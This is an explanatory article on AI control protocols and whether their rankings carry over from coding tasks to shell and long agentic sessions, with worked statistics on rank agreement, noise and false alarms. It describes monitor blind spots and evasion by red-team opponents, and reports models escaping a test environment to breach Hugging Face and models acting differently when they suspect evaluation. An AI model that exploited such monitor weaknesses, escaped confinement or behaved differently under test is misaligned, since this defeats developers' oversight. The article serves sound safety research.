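# Do rankings of AI control protocols carry over from coding tasks to shell and agentic settings?

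## What is being ranked, and why does the order matter?

An AI control protocol is a fixed procedure for using an AI model's work while limiting the harm the model could do if it were working against its users. It usually includes a second model that reads the first one's output, a rule for handling suspicious output, and some of a human reviewer's time. Researchers have compared protocols on short coding tasks, in sessions where a model types one command after another into a computer, and on long assignments that a model carries out with many tools. Each comparison ranks the protocols from best to worst. Anyone choosing a protocol for a kind of work that the tests did not cover needs to know whether that ranking would still hold.

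Developers use models they do not trust because their most capable models are also their most useful, and because they cannot reliably establish what a model will do in every situation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes of its research phase that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers intended. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A model in that position could do damage in undramatic ways, such as altering some figures in an experiment or burying a result that its developers would have wanted to see.

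In AI control, an untrusted model is a capable model that might be working against its users, though most untrusted models may well be harmless. A trusted model is a weaker one that the developer judges safe enough to rely on. The trusted model is too weak to do the hard work, and letting the untrusted model work unchecked is risky, so most control protocols divide the job between them.

### Four families of protocol

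In trusted monitoring, the trusted model reads the untrusted model's work and scores how suspicious it is. Work that scores above a set threshold goes to a human reviewer or is blocked.

Defer-to-trusted also begins with a suspicion score, but here the trusted model's own step replaces the suspicious one and the job carries on.

Under resampling, the system asks the untrusted model for the same step again and uses the extra answers to help decide what to run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading the reasoning models write before they act, that even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful when resampling takes few resources.

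Untrusted monitoring uses a copy of the untrusted model, or an equally capable model, to review the untrusted model's work. This monitor can follow work that a weaker one could not understand, but a copy may have the same flaws as the original.

These names cover two separate design choices. Trusted and untrusted monitoring differ in which model does the monitoring, while defer-to-trusted and resampling specify what happens after the monitor flags an output. A developer can combine either response with either kind of monitor. Each family also leaves details open, such as the threshold for flagging, the monitor's instructions and the number of extra answers. A published ranking therefore compares particular versions of these protocols, and a different version of the top protocol might have ranked lower.

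### Three settings

A setting is the kind of work testers use to try the protocols, and the simplest way to tell the coding, shell and agentic settings apart is by what the model produces.

On coding tasks, the untrusted model writes one complete program, such as a function that sorts hotel bookings by date. The monitor can read all of it before anyone runs it.

In a shell session, the model operates a computer by typing text commands. Setting up a web server can take dozens of commands, and each takes effect before the model writes the next.

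A long agentic task is broader still. The model acts as an agent, choosing its own next steps towards a goal, and may use a browser, a code editor, a database and a messaging service. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions can unfold over hours, days or weeks.

### Safety, usefulness and the opponent

Testers judge a protocol on safety and usefulness. Safety is the share of harmful attempts that the protocol stops. Usefulness is the share of honest work that the model still completes with the protocol in place. A protocol can trivially maximise safety alone by blocking everything, or usefulness alone by blocking nothing.

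Measuring safety requires someone to attempt harm. Testers cannot count on the model at hand to be hostile, so they use an opponent (also called the red team), a stand-in for a hostile model that tries to slip a harmful act into otherwise normal work. Korbak and colleagues argue that most of the risk might lie in cases where an adversary is trying to evade the monitor, and that a fair evaluation may therefore need a red team. To measure usefulness, testers have the same model do honest work under the same protocol, without an opponent, and count what gets finished. A safety figure therefore depends on the protocol, the opponent, and how many openings for harm the setting offers (its attack surface).

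Both figures rest partly on the monitor, which has two rates of its own: the catch rate, or share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, or share of harmless cases it flags. The rest depends on what happens after the flag. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones, that every task is a single step, and that the untrusted model, when honest, always succeeds. Three protocols use this same monitor:

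- Trusted monitoring blocks whatever the monitor flags. It stops 80% of attacks and loses the 10% of honest work that sets off a false alarm.
- Defer-to-trusted hands the flagged tasks to the trusted model. It also stops 80% of attacks, and it recovers as much of the lost work as the trusted model is able to do.
- A crude form of resampling asks once more, accepts the second answer if it passes, and otherwise blocks. If the monitor judges the second answer independently of the first, honest work gets through 90% + (10% × 90%) = 99% of the time. A hostile model that tries again gets through 20% + (80% × 20%) = 36% of the time, so safety drops to 64%.

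Suppose the trusted model can do half of the flagged tasks in an easy setting but only a tenth in a hard one.

| Protocol | Safety, both settings | Usefulness, easy setting | Usefulness, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring with blocking | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Defer-to-trusted | 80% | 95% | 91% |
| Resampling, one retry | 64% | 99% | 99% |

Defer-to-trusted ranks above blocking because it is equally safe and more useful, but ranking it against resampling requires deciding how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety. A common-sense rule is to set a minimum usefulness and choose the safest protocol that meets it. With a minimum of 94%, defer-to-trusted ranks first in the easy setting, but in the hard setting it falls below the minimum and resampling ranks first. This happens because the harder tasks are too difficult for the trusted model; the monitor is equally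 good in both settings, and the opponent is the same. With a minimum of 90%, the same protocol would have ranked first in both settings, so whether a ranking carries over depends partly on the rule used to produce it.

### Score against ranking

Moving to a new setting can change the protocols' scores, their order, or both. If three protocols stop 90%, 80% and 70% of attacks on coding tasks, and 60%, 50% and 40% in shell sessions, every score falls by 30 points but the order stays the same. If the shell scores were 60%, 65% and 40% instead, their average would be slightly higher, but a developer who chose the top protocol from the coding results would be using the second-best one for shell sessions.

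Whether a protocol's score or its rank matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to use at all needs the score, because even the top-ranked protocol may be bad. Someone who has already decided to use the model and must choose one protocol needs only the ranking, and mainly the top of it. This second decision can rest on weaker evidence, since a test can get the scores badly wrong and still be a good guide to which protocol to choose.

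OpenAI has published a real example of this, though it concerns models rather than protocols. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models' results on a safety test, which checked whether a model respects warnings, with their behaviour in comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's Spanish-language press report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test was a poor measure of how well the models behaved in real use, but OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so it kept some value for comparing them.

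The "tended to" deserves some weight. Write *t* for a model's test score and *g* for the amount it gains on moving to real use. Model A leads model B in the test, and it keeps that lead in real use only if

*t*(A) − *t*(B) > *g*(B) − *g*(A).

A uniform gain of any size reverses nothing, because the right-hand side is then zero. Uneven gains can reverse any pair whose test scores are close enough. The largest and smallest gains among the six models differed by 27.2 points, enough for quite a few swaps. This result is tentative because, as the researchers acknowledge, they studied only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Statisticians measure this sort of partial agreement between two orderings with a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

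The study also suggests why gains might be uneven. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. If some models misread a test more often than others, their scores will be too low by different amounts, making the ranking less reliable. Comparing protocols is more complicated, since the monitor and the opponent can each respond differently to a new setting. There is no reason to assume that protocols will keep their order as well as those models did, or that they will do worse.

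### Choosing a protocol on borrowed evidence

The nearest thing to an official description of this research is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came from a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of government safety institutes who took part as individuals, and it lists research priorities but makes no policy. Its chapter on control calls monitoring and intervention "nearly ubiquitous" among frontier AI systems, with varying rigour, and adds that monitors are imperfect and open to attack. It lists the monitoring of "untrusted smarter systems" by humans and relatively trusted weaker systems among the frontiers of research. It also names as a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing,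 while developers give them more and more of that work. Developers are thus using these methods before research has established which arrangement to prefer, and the chapter does not rank the methods.

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built to work alone for very long periods after the company saw unwanted behaviour during limited internal use that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. Its earlier safeguards had judged actions one at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. OpenAI explains that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome no one would have approved. It therefore added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often, which is a practical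 example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. By November, according to OpenAI, it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It later did the same with a serious incident from July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay, the expanded system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

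These results are encouraging but help little in choosing between protocols. Replaying an incident shows whether one system would have caught one known failure. It doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary work or show whether deferring to a trusted model or resampling would have done better. Ranking protocols requires testing several of them against many harmful attempts by the same opponent, and running honest tasks to measure how much they interfere with ordinary work. That is far easier on short tasks with checkable answers than on a company's own week-long sessions, where known cases of harm may be few. So a developer supervising a long-running agent will choose a protocol partly based on tests that other people ran on other work. OpenAI writes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, and recommends that an evaluation reflect both the kind and the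 length of the sessions a model will really run.

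## How can one tell whether a ranking has transferred?

To check whether a ranking has transferred, testers need to rank the same protocols in both settings and measure how closely the two rankings agree. The result can depend on the measure used, because some measures compare the whole order and others only the top-ranked protocol.

In a hypothetical example, testers measure the catch rates of four monitoring methods on coding tasks and then in two new settings, keeping the false-alarm rate the same throughout.

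| Method | Coding | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 75% |

The average catch rate falls from 79% in coding to 55% in the second setting and 68% in the third. The average falls less in the third setting than in the second, but the ranking changes far more.

### Agreement across the whole order

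Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time. If *a* pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and *s* pairs have swapped, then

τ = (*a* − *s*) / (*a* + *s*).

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Four methods make six pairs. Only A and B swap between coding and the second setting, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In the third setting, A drops below B, C and D, which keep their order among themselves. Three pairs hold and three swap, so τ = 0. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so 0.67 means that one pair in six has swapped. At 0, half have swapped, and using the old ranking to pick the better of two methods is no more accurate than flipping a coin.

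Spearman's correlation (ρ) depends on how far each method moves. With *d* for the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* for the number of methods, *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI models as judges, gives the formula as

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the second setting, A and B each move one place, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the third, A moves three places and the others move one each, so Σ*d*² = 12 and ρ = −0.2. Squaring gives long moves extra weight, so A's fall accounts for 9 of the 12.

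The two coefficients can also differ substantially on real data. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can forecast the effects of changes to a company, compared the benchmark ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. Spearman's ρ was 0.92. The two rankings agreed on which model was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.78. A "correlation of 0.8" is therefore ambiguous unless the coefficient is named. Some researchers report both. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) gives both coefficients for its predictions of models' full benchmark results from a fraction of the questions.

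Standard definitions of Kendall's tau, such as those in *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (2022), assume that no two items tie. Small or easy tests often produce ties. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for AI agents in which 20 teams on one track had only eight different public scores. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

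With three or more settings, Kendall's W expresses their overall agreement as one number from 0 to 1. Each setting acts as a judge who ranks all the methods, and W depends on the sum of the ranks that each method collects. As *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) explains, judges who agree give one item all the first places and another all the last, which pulls the sums far apart, while random disagreement leaves every sum near the mean. Let *m* be the number of settings and *S* the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their mean. The formula, which *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets out in full, is then

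W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

In the example, A's ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, B's to 4, C's to 8 and D's to 11, around a mean of 7.5. That makes *S* = 25 and W = 300/540 = 0.56. This is weak evidence of agreement, because random rankings give an average W of about 1/*m*, here 0.33, and three random rankings of four methods reach 0.56 or more about one time in five. W also combines pairs of settings that agree well with pairs that don't. The three pairs here have Spearman correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, and a developer would want to see all three.

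Even perfect agreement between rankings can be uninformative. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* cautions that "more concordant" does not mean "better". Suppose A to D were the same monitor with four different thresholds. Versions that flag more would catch more in every setting, so tau, ρ and W would all equal 1, but the developer would have learned nothing about which method is better at telling harmful work from harmless. This is why the testers in the example held the false-alarm rate constant.

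### The cost of a wrong choice

Regret measures what a wrong choice would cost a developer who will use only one method. It is the best score available in the new setting minus the score there of the method that ranked first in the old one:

regret = max *s*(*i*) − *s*(*w*),

where *s*(*i*) is the score of method *i* in the new setting and *w* is the old winner. Choosing A on the coding results costs 70 − 68 = 2 points in the second setting and 80 − 40 = 40 points in the third.

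Tau is no substitute for regret. In a hypothetical fourth setting, A catches 80%, D 60%, C 50% and B 40%. Three of the six pairs have swapped, so τ is 0, as in the third setting. But A is still the best method, so regret is zero.

Regret is easier to interpret when compared with that of a random choice. Picking one of the four methods at random would give an average regret of 15.5 points in the second setting and about 12 in the third. Following the coding ranking was therefore much better than choosing at random in the second setting and much worse in the third.

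Retesting the top few candidates in the new setting reduces the danger of choosing a poor one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which examines whether small training runs can identify the best data for a large model, defines shortlist regret as the gap between the best option overall and the best of the *k* options that ranked highest in the small runs. In the example, the top two methods in coding are A and B. B is the best method in both new settings, so a developer who tested A and B in each would have no regret. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) reports rank correlations, shortlist regret and whether the shortlist contains a best model, so readers can judge the ranking separately from the choice it leads to.

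Real rankings sometimes fail on both counts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ran 23 language models on four common-sense benchmarks, revised versions of them, and eight tasks that call for related kinds of reasoning. Some rankings transferred well. The correlation (ρ) between the WinoGrande benchmark and a task about false beliefs was 0.88, but several correlations with a task about implied meaning were negative. The paper also compared the top three models in the benchmark and task rankings by dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on either. The average never exceeded 0.25, which is little more than one model in common. Across all the comparisons, models moved by six places on average, only somewhat less than the 7.7 or so expected between two random orders.

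### How little four methods can prove

Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders. If the order in a new setting were random, it would match the old order 1 time in 24, or about 4%, and the old winner would stay first 1 time in 4. Three more orders differ from the old one only by swapping two neighbouring methods. The τ of 0.67 in the second setting looks like good transfer, but a τ at least that high would occur by chance 4 times in 24, or one time in six.

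Statisticians usually call a result significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With four methods, only perfect agreement passes, with a probability of 1 in 24, or about 4%, and only if the testers decided beforehand to look for agreement alone. If they would have found an exact reversal equally striking, they must count it too. The probability then rises to 2 in 24, or about 8%, and no possible outcome is significant. A fifth method helps because only 5 of the 120 possible orders differ from a given ranking by at most one swap of adjacent methods, so a match that close is as unlikely by chance as a perfect match among four.

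The correlation also depends on which methods are compared. D ranks last in both coding and the second setting, and three of the five pairs that keep their order include D. Without D, τ falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the testers instead add two very weak methods that rank below the other four, in the same order in both settings, τ rises to 0.87. Weak baselines can therefore produce a high correlation while the order of the serious candidates remains unsettled.

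A weak correlation does not prove that a ranking failed to transfer. Random shuffling is an extreme assumption, since a method with a much better monitor will probably do well in most settings. A test that cannot rule out chance usually cannot rule out excellent transfer either. On the execution track of the competition that Patel and colleagues describe, the public and hidden rankings of 13 teams had a ρ of −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. On the planning track, with 20 teams, ρ was clearly positive, at 0.69. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats its intervals for rank agreement as exploratory because some of its benchmarks had only six or seven models, which is still more than the number of items in a comparison of four protocols.

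### Noise in the scores

The example has so far treated catch rates as exact. Real testers estimate them from a limited number of harmful attempts, and two methods can swap places through luck alone. The number of attempts per method needed to tell catch rate *p*₁ from *p*₂ is roughly

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Testers would need about 900 attempts per method to distinguish catch rates of 80% and 85%. With only 100 each, the worse method would score higher about 15% of the time. If testers ran this smaller comparison once in each of two settings, the ranking would differ between them about a quarter of the time, even if neither method's catch rate had changed.

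The required number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the gap. Confirming that B's 70% really beats A's 68% in the second setting would take about 8,400 attempts per method, while confirming that B's 80% beats A's 40% in the third would take about 20. The mistakes that cause the most regret therefore take the fewest attempts to detect. Anyone relying on tau would still need to resolve the small gaps, because tau gives a two-point swap the same weight as a forty-point one.

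Testers need fewer attempts if they run the same ones against every method. If two methods differ by five points and disagree on only 15% of attempts, about 470 shared attempts are enough, instead of 900 for each method. But attempts that repeat one idea on similar tasks are not independent, so 900 of them may give no more information than a much smaller, varied set.

Large tests of AI models have the same limits. In a preliminary run of *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of 899 questions, random halves of the questions reproduced the order of the top ten models with an average τ of 0.89 and kept the leader first in 94% of draws, but gaps below roughly two points were too small to resolve. The model that ranked second on *RehearsalBench* came fifth on real changes, where scores in fourth to eighth place were so close that small differences could reorder the models. *STRABLE* (2026),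 a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the τ to expect between two independent tests of equal size. Disagreement shrinks exponentially as the tests grow, at a rate that depends on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

Noise therefore puts a ceiling on the agreement that anyone can observe. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this ceiling by drawing small samples from a single benchmark and checking how well the order on each sample matches the full order. Testers of control protocols could do something similar by splitting their coding trials at random and ranking the protocols on each half. If the halves typically agree with a τ of only 0.7, then a τ of 0.67 between coding and shell sessions is no evidence that the setting made a difference. (Half a test is also noisier than the whole, so this estimate errs on the low side.)

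Regret tends to be overestimated when testers use the same trials to find the best method and to measure its lead, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. Fresh trials remove this bias. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, took similar care with a rule for choosing the training settings of image classifiers, developing it on two datasets and freezing it before any testing on 14 tasks from two others. The rule's average advantage over the ordinary rule was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. Results on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. Zaveri rightly claims neither an improvement nor equivalence, since the interval includes both harm and benefit.

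### Ranking on two measures at once

All these measures assume that each method has one score, but a control protocol has two, safety and usefulness. One protocol clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If it is safer but less useful, neither ranks above the other. A ranking in which some pairs have no order is called a partial order. Patel and colleagues report a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed for AI agents looking up documents in industrial maintenance. A single search was 50–68% accurate and took 9 to 20 seconds, while a search in several steps was about 90% accurate and took roughly two minutes. The better choice depends on how long the user can wait.

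Testers turn a partial order into a ranking by comparing protocols at the same level of usefulness. They adjust each protocol's threshold until all of them let the same share of honest work through, then rank them by safety. The ranking may change at a different level of usefulness, as these invented figures show.

| Usefulness held at | Attacks that protocol P stops | Attacks that protocol Q stops |
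|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 85% | 78% | 88% |

Suppose protocol P's monitor gives very high scores to blatant attacks and misses the rest, while protocol Q's monitor gives middling scores to nearly all attacks and so catches them only when the threshold is low. Suppose also that each protocol performs the same in coding as in shell sessions. If one team tests both protocols on coding at 95% usefulness, and another tests them in shell sessions at 85%, which allows a lower threshold, P will rank first in coding and Q will rank first in the shell, even though the setting had no effect.

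To fix this, testers can compare the rankings at the same several levels of usefulness in each setting and report τ and regret at each level. Averaging safety over all the levels into a single ranking would hide the crossing, which matters because a developer has to run a protocol at one particular level. If a protocol cannot reach the chosen level, as happened to defer-to-trusted in the hard setting of the earlier example, testers should report that it failed to qualify, since leaving it out would make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

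### Comparing rankings from separate studies

Researchers have compared control protocols in all three kinds of setting, but calculating τ between rankings from separate studies may not isolate the effect of the setting. The studies can also differ in their models, tasks, opponents and thresholds. When all of these change along with the setting, their effects are confounded, meaning that one cannot tell from the results which change had which effect.

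Let *L*₁ be the lead of protocol P over protocol Q in a coding study, in points of safety, and *L*₂ its lead in a shell study. As a simplification, suppose that the effects add up:

*L*₂ = *L*₁ + setting + models + tasks + opponent + threshold + noise,

where each term is the amount by which that change helps P relative to Q. The studies supply *L*₁ and *L*₂ and therefore only the total of the six terms. If P leads by 10 points in coding and trails by 5 in the shell, the total is −15. The shell setting may be responsible for all of it. Equally, the second study may have used an opponent that was particularly good at evading P's monitor, which cost P 20 points while the setting gave it 5 back. In that case the setting favoured P, and the reversal points in the wrong direction.

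A matching order is just as hard to interpret. Suppose P leads Q by 10 points in both studies. The move to shell sessions may have made no difference, or it may have lowered P's score by 15 points relative to Q's while a stronger trusted model raised it by the same amount. In the second case, a developer who assumed that the setting didn't matter and kept the older trusted model would find Q ahead by 5 points. The effects may also not be additive, since a stronger trusted model could help a great deal on short tasks and hardly at all on long ones. Separating the effects takes a crossed design, which tests every protocol under every combination of conditions.

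Patel and colleagues report an experiment with 2,420 runs of agents that maintain electrical transformers. Researchers varied how the agents connected to their tools independently of how they organised their work. The standardised connection added delay without improving quality, while changing the organisation alone raised the success rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. If the researchers had made both changes at once, they could easily have credited the connection with the improvement. Zaveri is similarly cautious and does not pool two studies from the same paper, because they differ in datasets, model families, how they generate candidates and the units they repeat.

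Published rankings may also have few protocols in common. Three shared protocols have only six possible orders, so two rankings would agree perfectly by chance one time in six. Even protocols with the same name may be different versions.

A careful study compares all its protocols on the same models and tasks, against the same opponent and at the same level of usefulness, so its ranking is good evidence about those conditions. If the rankings from two such studies differ by more than noise can explain, the order depends on at least one of the things that changed between them, and a developer has reason to test again before relying on either. If the rankings match, the order held under that particular combination of changes. This is useful because the developer's own work will probably differ from any published test in several ways at once. An order that held across many dissimilar studies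 would be a reasonable first guess for the next case, even if nobody could say why it held. But without knowing why, the developer could not tell which conditions would have to stay the same.

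## What changes when one answer becomes a long session?

The most obvious difference between a coding task and a shell or agentic session is length, and much of its effect can be calculated without running experiments. The monitor judges one program in a coding task but may judge 50 or 500 actions in a session, and the developer mostly cares about the session as a whole.

### How errors add up

To get from single actions to whole sessions, testers need a rule. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for AI agents, uses the common one: a run counts as unsafe if the filter objects to any step in it. An honest session then avoids a false alarm only if the monitor passes every action. If the false-alarm rate per action is *f*, the session has *n* actions and the errors are independent,

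session false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of honest coding tasks would, at the same rate per action, wrongly flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of honest 50-action sessions. If each flag ended the session, only 36% of honest sessions would finish.

To keep the session rate at 2%, a developer has to make the monitor much less sensitive. For a session of 50 actions, solving the formula for *f* gives a limit of 1 − 0.98^(1/50), or about 0.04% per action. For 500 actions, the limit is about 0.004%. Monitors miss more harm at a stricter threshold, and some lose far more of their catch rate than others.

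### When detection curves cross

Each threshold gives a monitor one catch rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where it flags everything and both are 100%. A coding test at a 2% false-alarm rate compares monitors at one point along their curves, but in a 50-action session the developer has to use a point with one-fiftieth of that rate, or 0.04% per action. These invented figures show how the comparison can change between those two points.

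| False-alarm rate per action | Method A catches | Method B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.04% | 10% | 40% |

A leads by 20 points on single answers, but B leads by 30 at the threshold that long sessions require, even though the monitors, the model and the kind of harm are the same. Protocols P and Q changed order in the earlier example because two teams had chosen different levels of usefulness. Here the order would reverse even if the teams agreed to lose no more than 2% of honest work in each setting.

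A monitor's curve will look like A's if the cases it rates most suspicious are a mix of harmful and harmless ones. This seems to be common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for AI agents and found that 39.4% to 57.9% were for safe runs, depending on the monitor and dataset. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have discarded many of both. A curve like B's requires some harmful actions to look worse than almost anything an honest model does.

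Researchers often summarise a whole curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. That number gives little weight to the very low false-alarm rates that matter in long sessions. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although it concerns ordinary failures and not attacks. Its agent operated a desktop computer on 361 tasks and failed 71. Over complete runs, the paper's monitor had an area of 0.828, while counting the tokens (word fragments) that the agent produced gave 0.802, a difference that chance could explain. When the alarm had to go off during the run, with false alarms allowed on 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 41% of failures and token counting caught 34%. With 20% allowed, the figures were 56% and 38%, so the monitor stayed ahead and its lead grew from 7 to 18 percentage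 points.

CURA's alarm also shows a way around the simple compounding formula. It keeps a running total *W* of suspicion, which changes at each step according to

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*) − 0.5),

where *S*(*t*) measures how unusual step *t* looks. Ordinary steps drain the total and a series of odd ones fills it, so one strange action need not set off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold from the share of whole successful runs that it would interrupt. A coding task with one answer gives such a monitor nothing to accumulate, and its rank there may reveal little about its rank in a session.

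Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a judge that raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval still reached 3.6%. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit after a test with no false alarms at about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is at most 2% therefore takes about 150 harmless cases, and showing that it is at most 0.04% takes about 7,500. Since 7,500 actions make up 150 sessions of 50 actions each, testers who can run whole sessions may as well measure the false-alarm rate per session directly.

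### More chances to catch harm

Long sessions can also make harm easier to catch. An agent that steals a password may have to find it, copy it, open a connection, send it and delete the evidence. If the monitor has *k* separate chances and catches each step with probability *c*, it catches the session with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ. With five visible steps at the strict threshold, A catches 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of harmful sessions and B catches 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. B does better than either method did on single answers, despite the stricter threshold. A also improves, but it would need about a dozen visible steps to get back to 70%.

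These figures depend heavily on errors being independent, which they usually aren't. A monitor that misses one step will probably miss the next for the same reason. *TRACE* (2026), which compresses long agent records so that a safety monitor can assess them, found recurring causes behind its errors. Most misses involved harm that showed only in the connection between steps, such as information going somewhere the user had not authorised. Most false alarms came from treating security vocabulary, such as "webshell", as evidence of wrongdoing. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 9,429 generated coding-agent runs, tested a fixed-rule monitor that caught no cases of privilege escalation or resource hijacking, so five more steps of the same kind would not have helped it.

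Suppose A and B each miss every step in half of all harmful sessions, and catch each step in the other half at twice their average rate. Their averages are still 10% and 40% per step, but over five steps A catches 34% of sessions and B catches 50%, so B's lead shrinks from 51 points to 16. The ranking could even reverse if the two monitors differ in how strongly their errors are correlated. If B's errors were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 40% however many steps it checked, while A with independent errors would reach 41% after five steps and 47% after six.

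Long sessions are less of a problem, though, if false alarms cluster in a few sessions. If all the false alarms came from one honest session in ten, in which the monitor flagged a fifth of the actions, the average would still be 2% per action, but only about 10% of sessions would contain a false alarm instead of 64%. In the extreme case, where the monitor flagged every action in 2% of honest sessions and nothing in the rest, the session rate would already be 2%, so the developer could leave the threshold alone and A would keep its lead. Whether the order of A and B reverses therefore depends on how false alarms cluster within sessions, which testers cannot learn from separate coding tasks.

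### After the flag

The calculation so far assumes that a flag ends the session, but control protocols respond to flags differently. Suppose three protocols use method A's monitor at its original threshold, with a 70% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, over 50 actions. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the untrusted model, when honest, would always finish the task if nobody interfered.

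| Response to a flag | Honest sessions completed | Single harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Block the session | 36% | 70% |
| Use the trusted model's action | 95% | 70% |
| Ask once more, then block | 98% | 49% |

The figure for defer-to-trusted assumes that each replacement keeps the task on course 95% of the time. The monitor flags an average of one honest action per session, so the protocol loses about 5% of the work. Resampling blocks an honest session only when the monitor flags both answers to the same request. This happens for 2% × 2% = 0.04% of actions, which is the limit for a 50-action session. Resampling lowers A's catch rate to 70% × 70% = 49%, but that is still higher than B's 40% and the 10% A would have if the developer raised its threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate. A therefore looked unsuitable for long sessions on its own, but is the better choice when combined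 with resampling.

All of this requires the monitor to evaluate the second answer independently of the first. If something in the task itself triggers the monitor, such as a legitimate request to remove a webshell, the monitor will flag every answer. Resampling then saves little honest work, while a hostile model may still benefit from the extra attempt.

Defer-to-trusted loses more tasks as replacements accumulate. If each replacement keeps the task on course 95% of the time, ten of them leave about 60% of tasks intact (0.95¹⁰). A 50-action session reaches ten replacements if the monitor flags 20% of honest actions, and a 500-action session reaches ten if it flags only 2%. In that longer session, resampling with one retry would lose about 18% of honest work, and blocking would lose nearly all of it. A protocol that loses little honest work in a shell session of moderate length could therefore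 lose much more on a long agentic task, even with the same two models and the same monitor.

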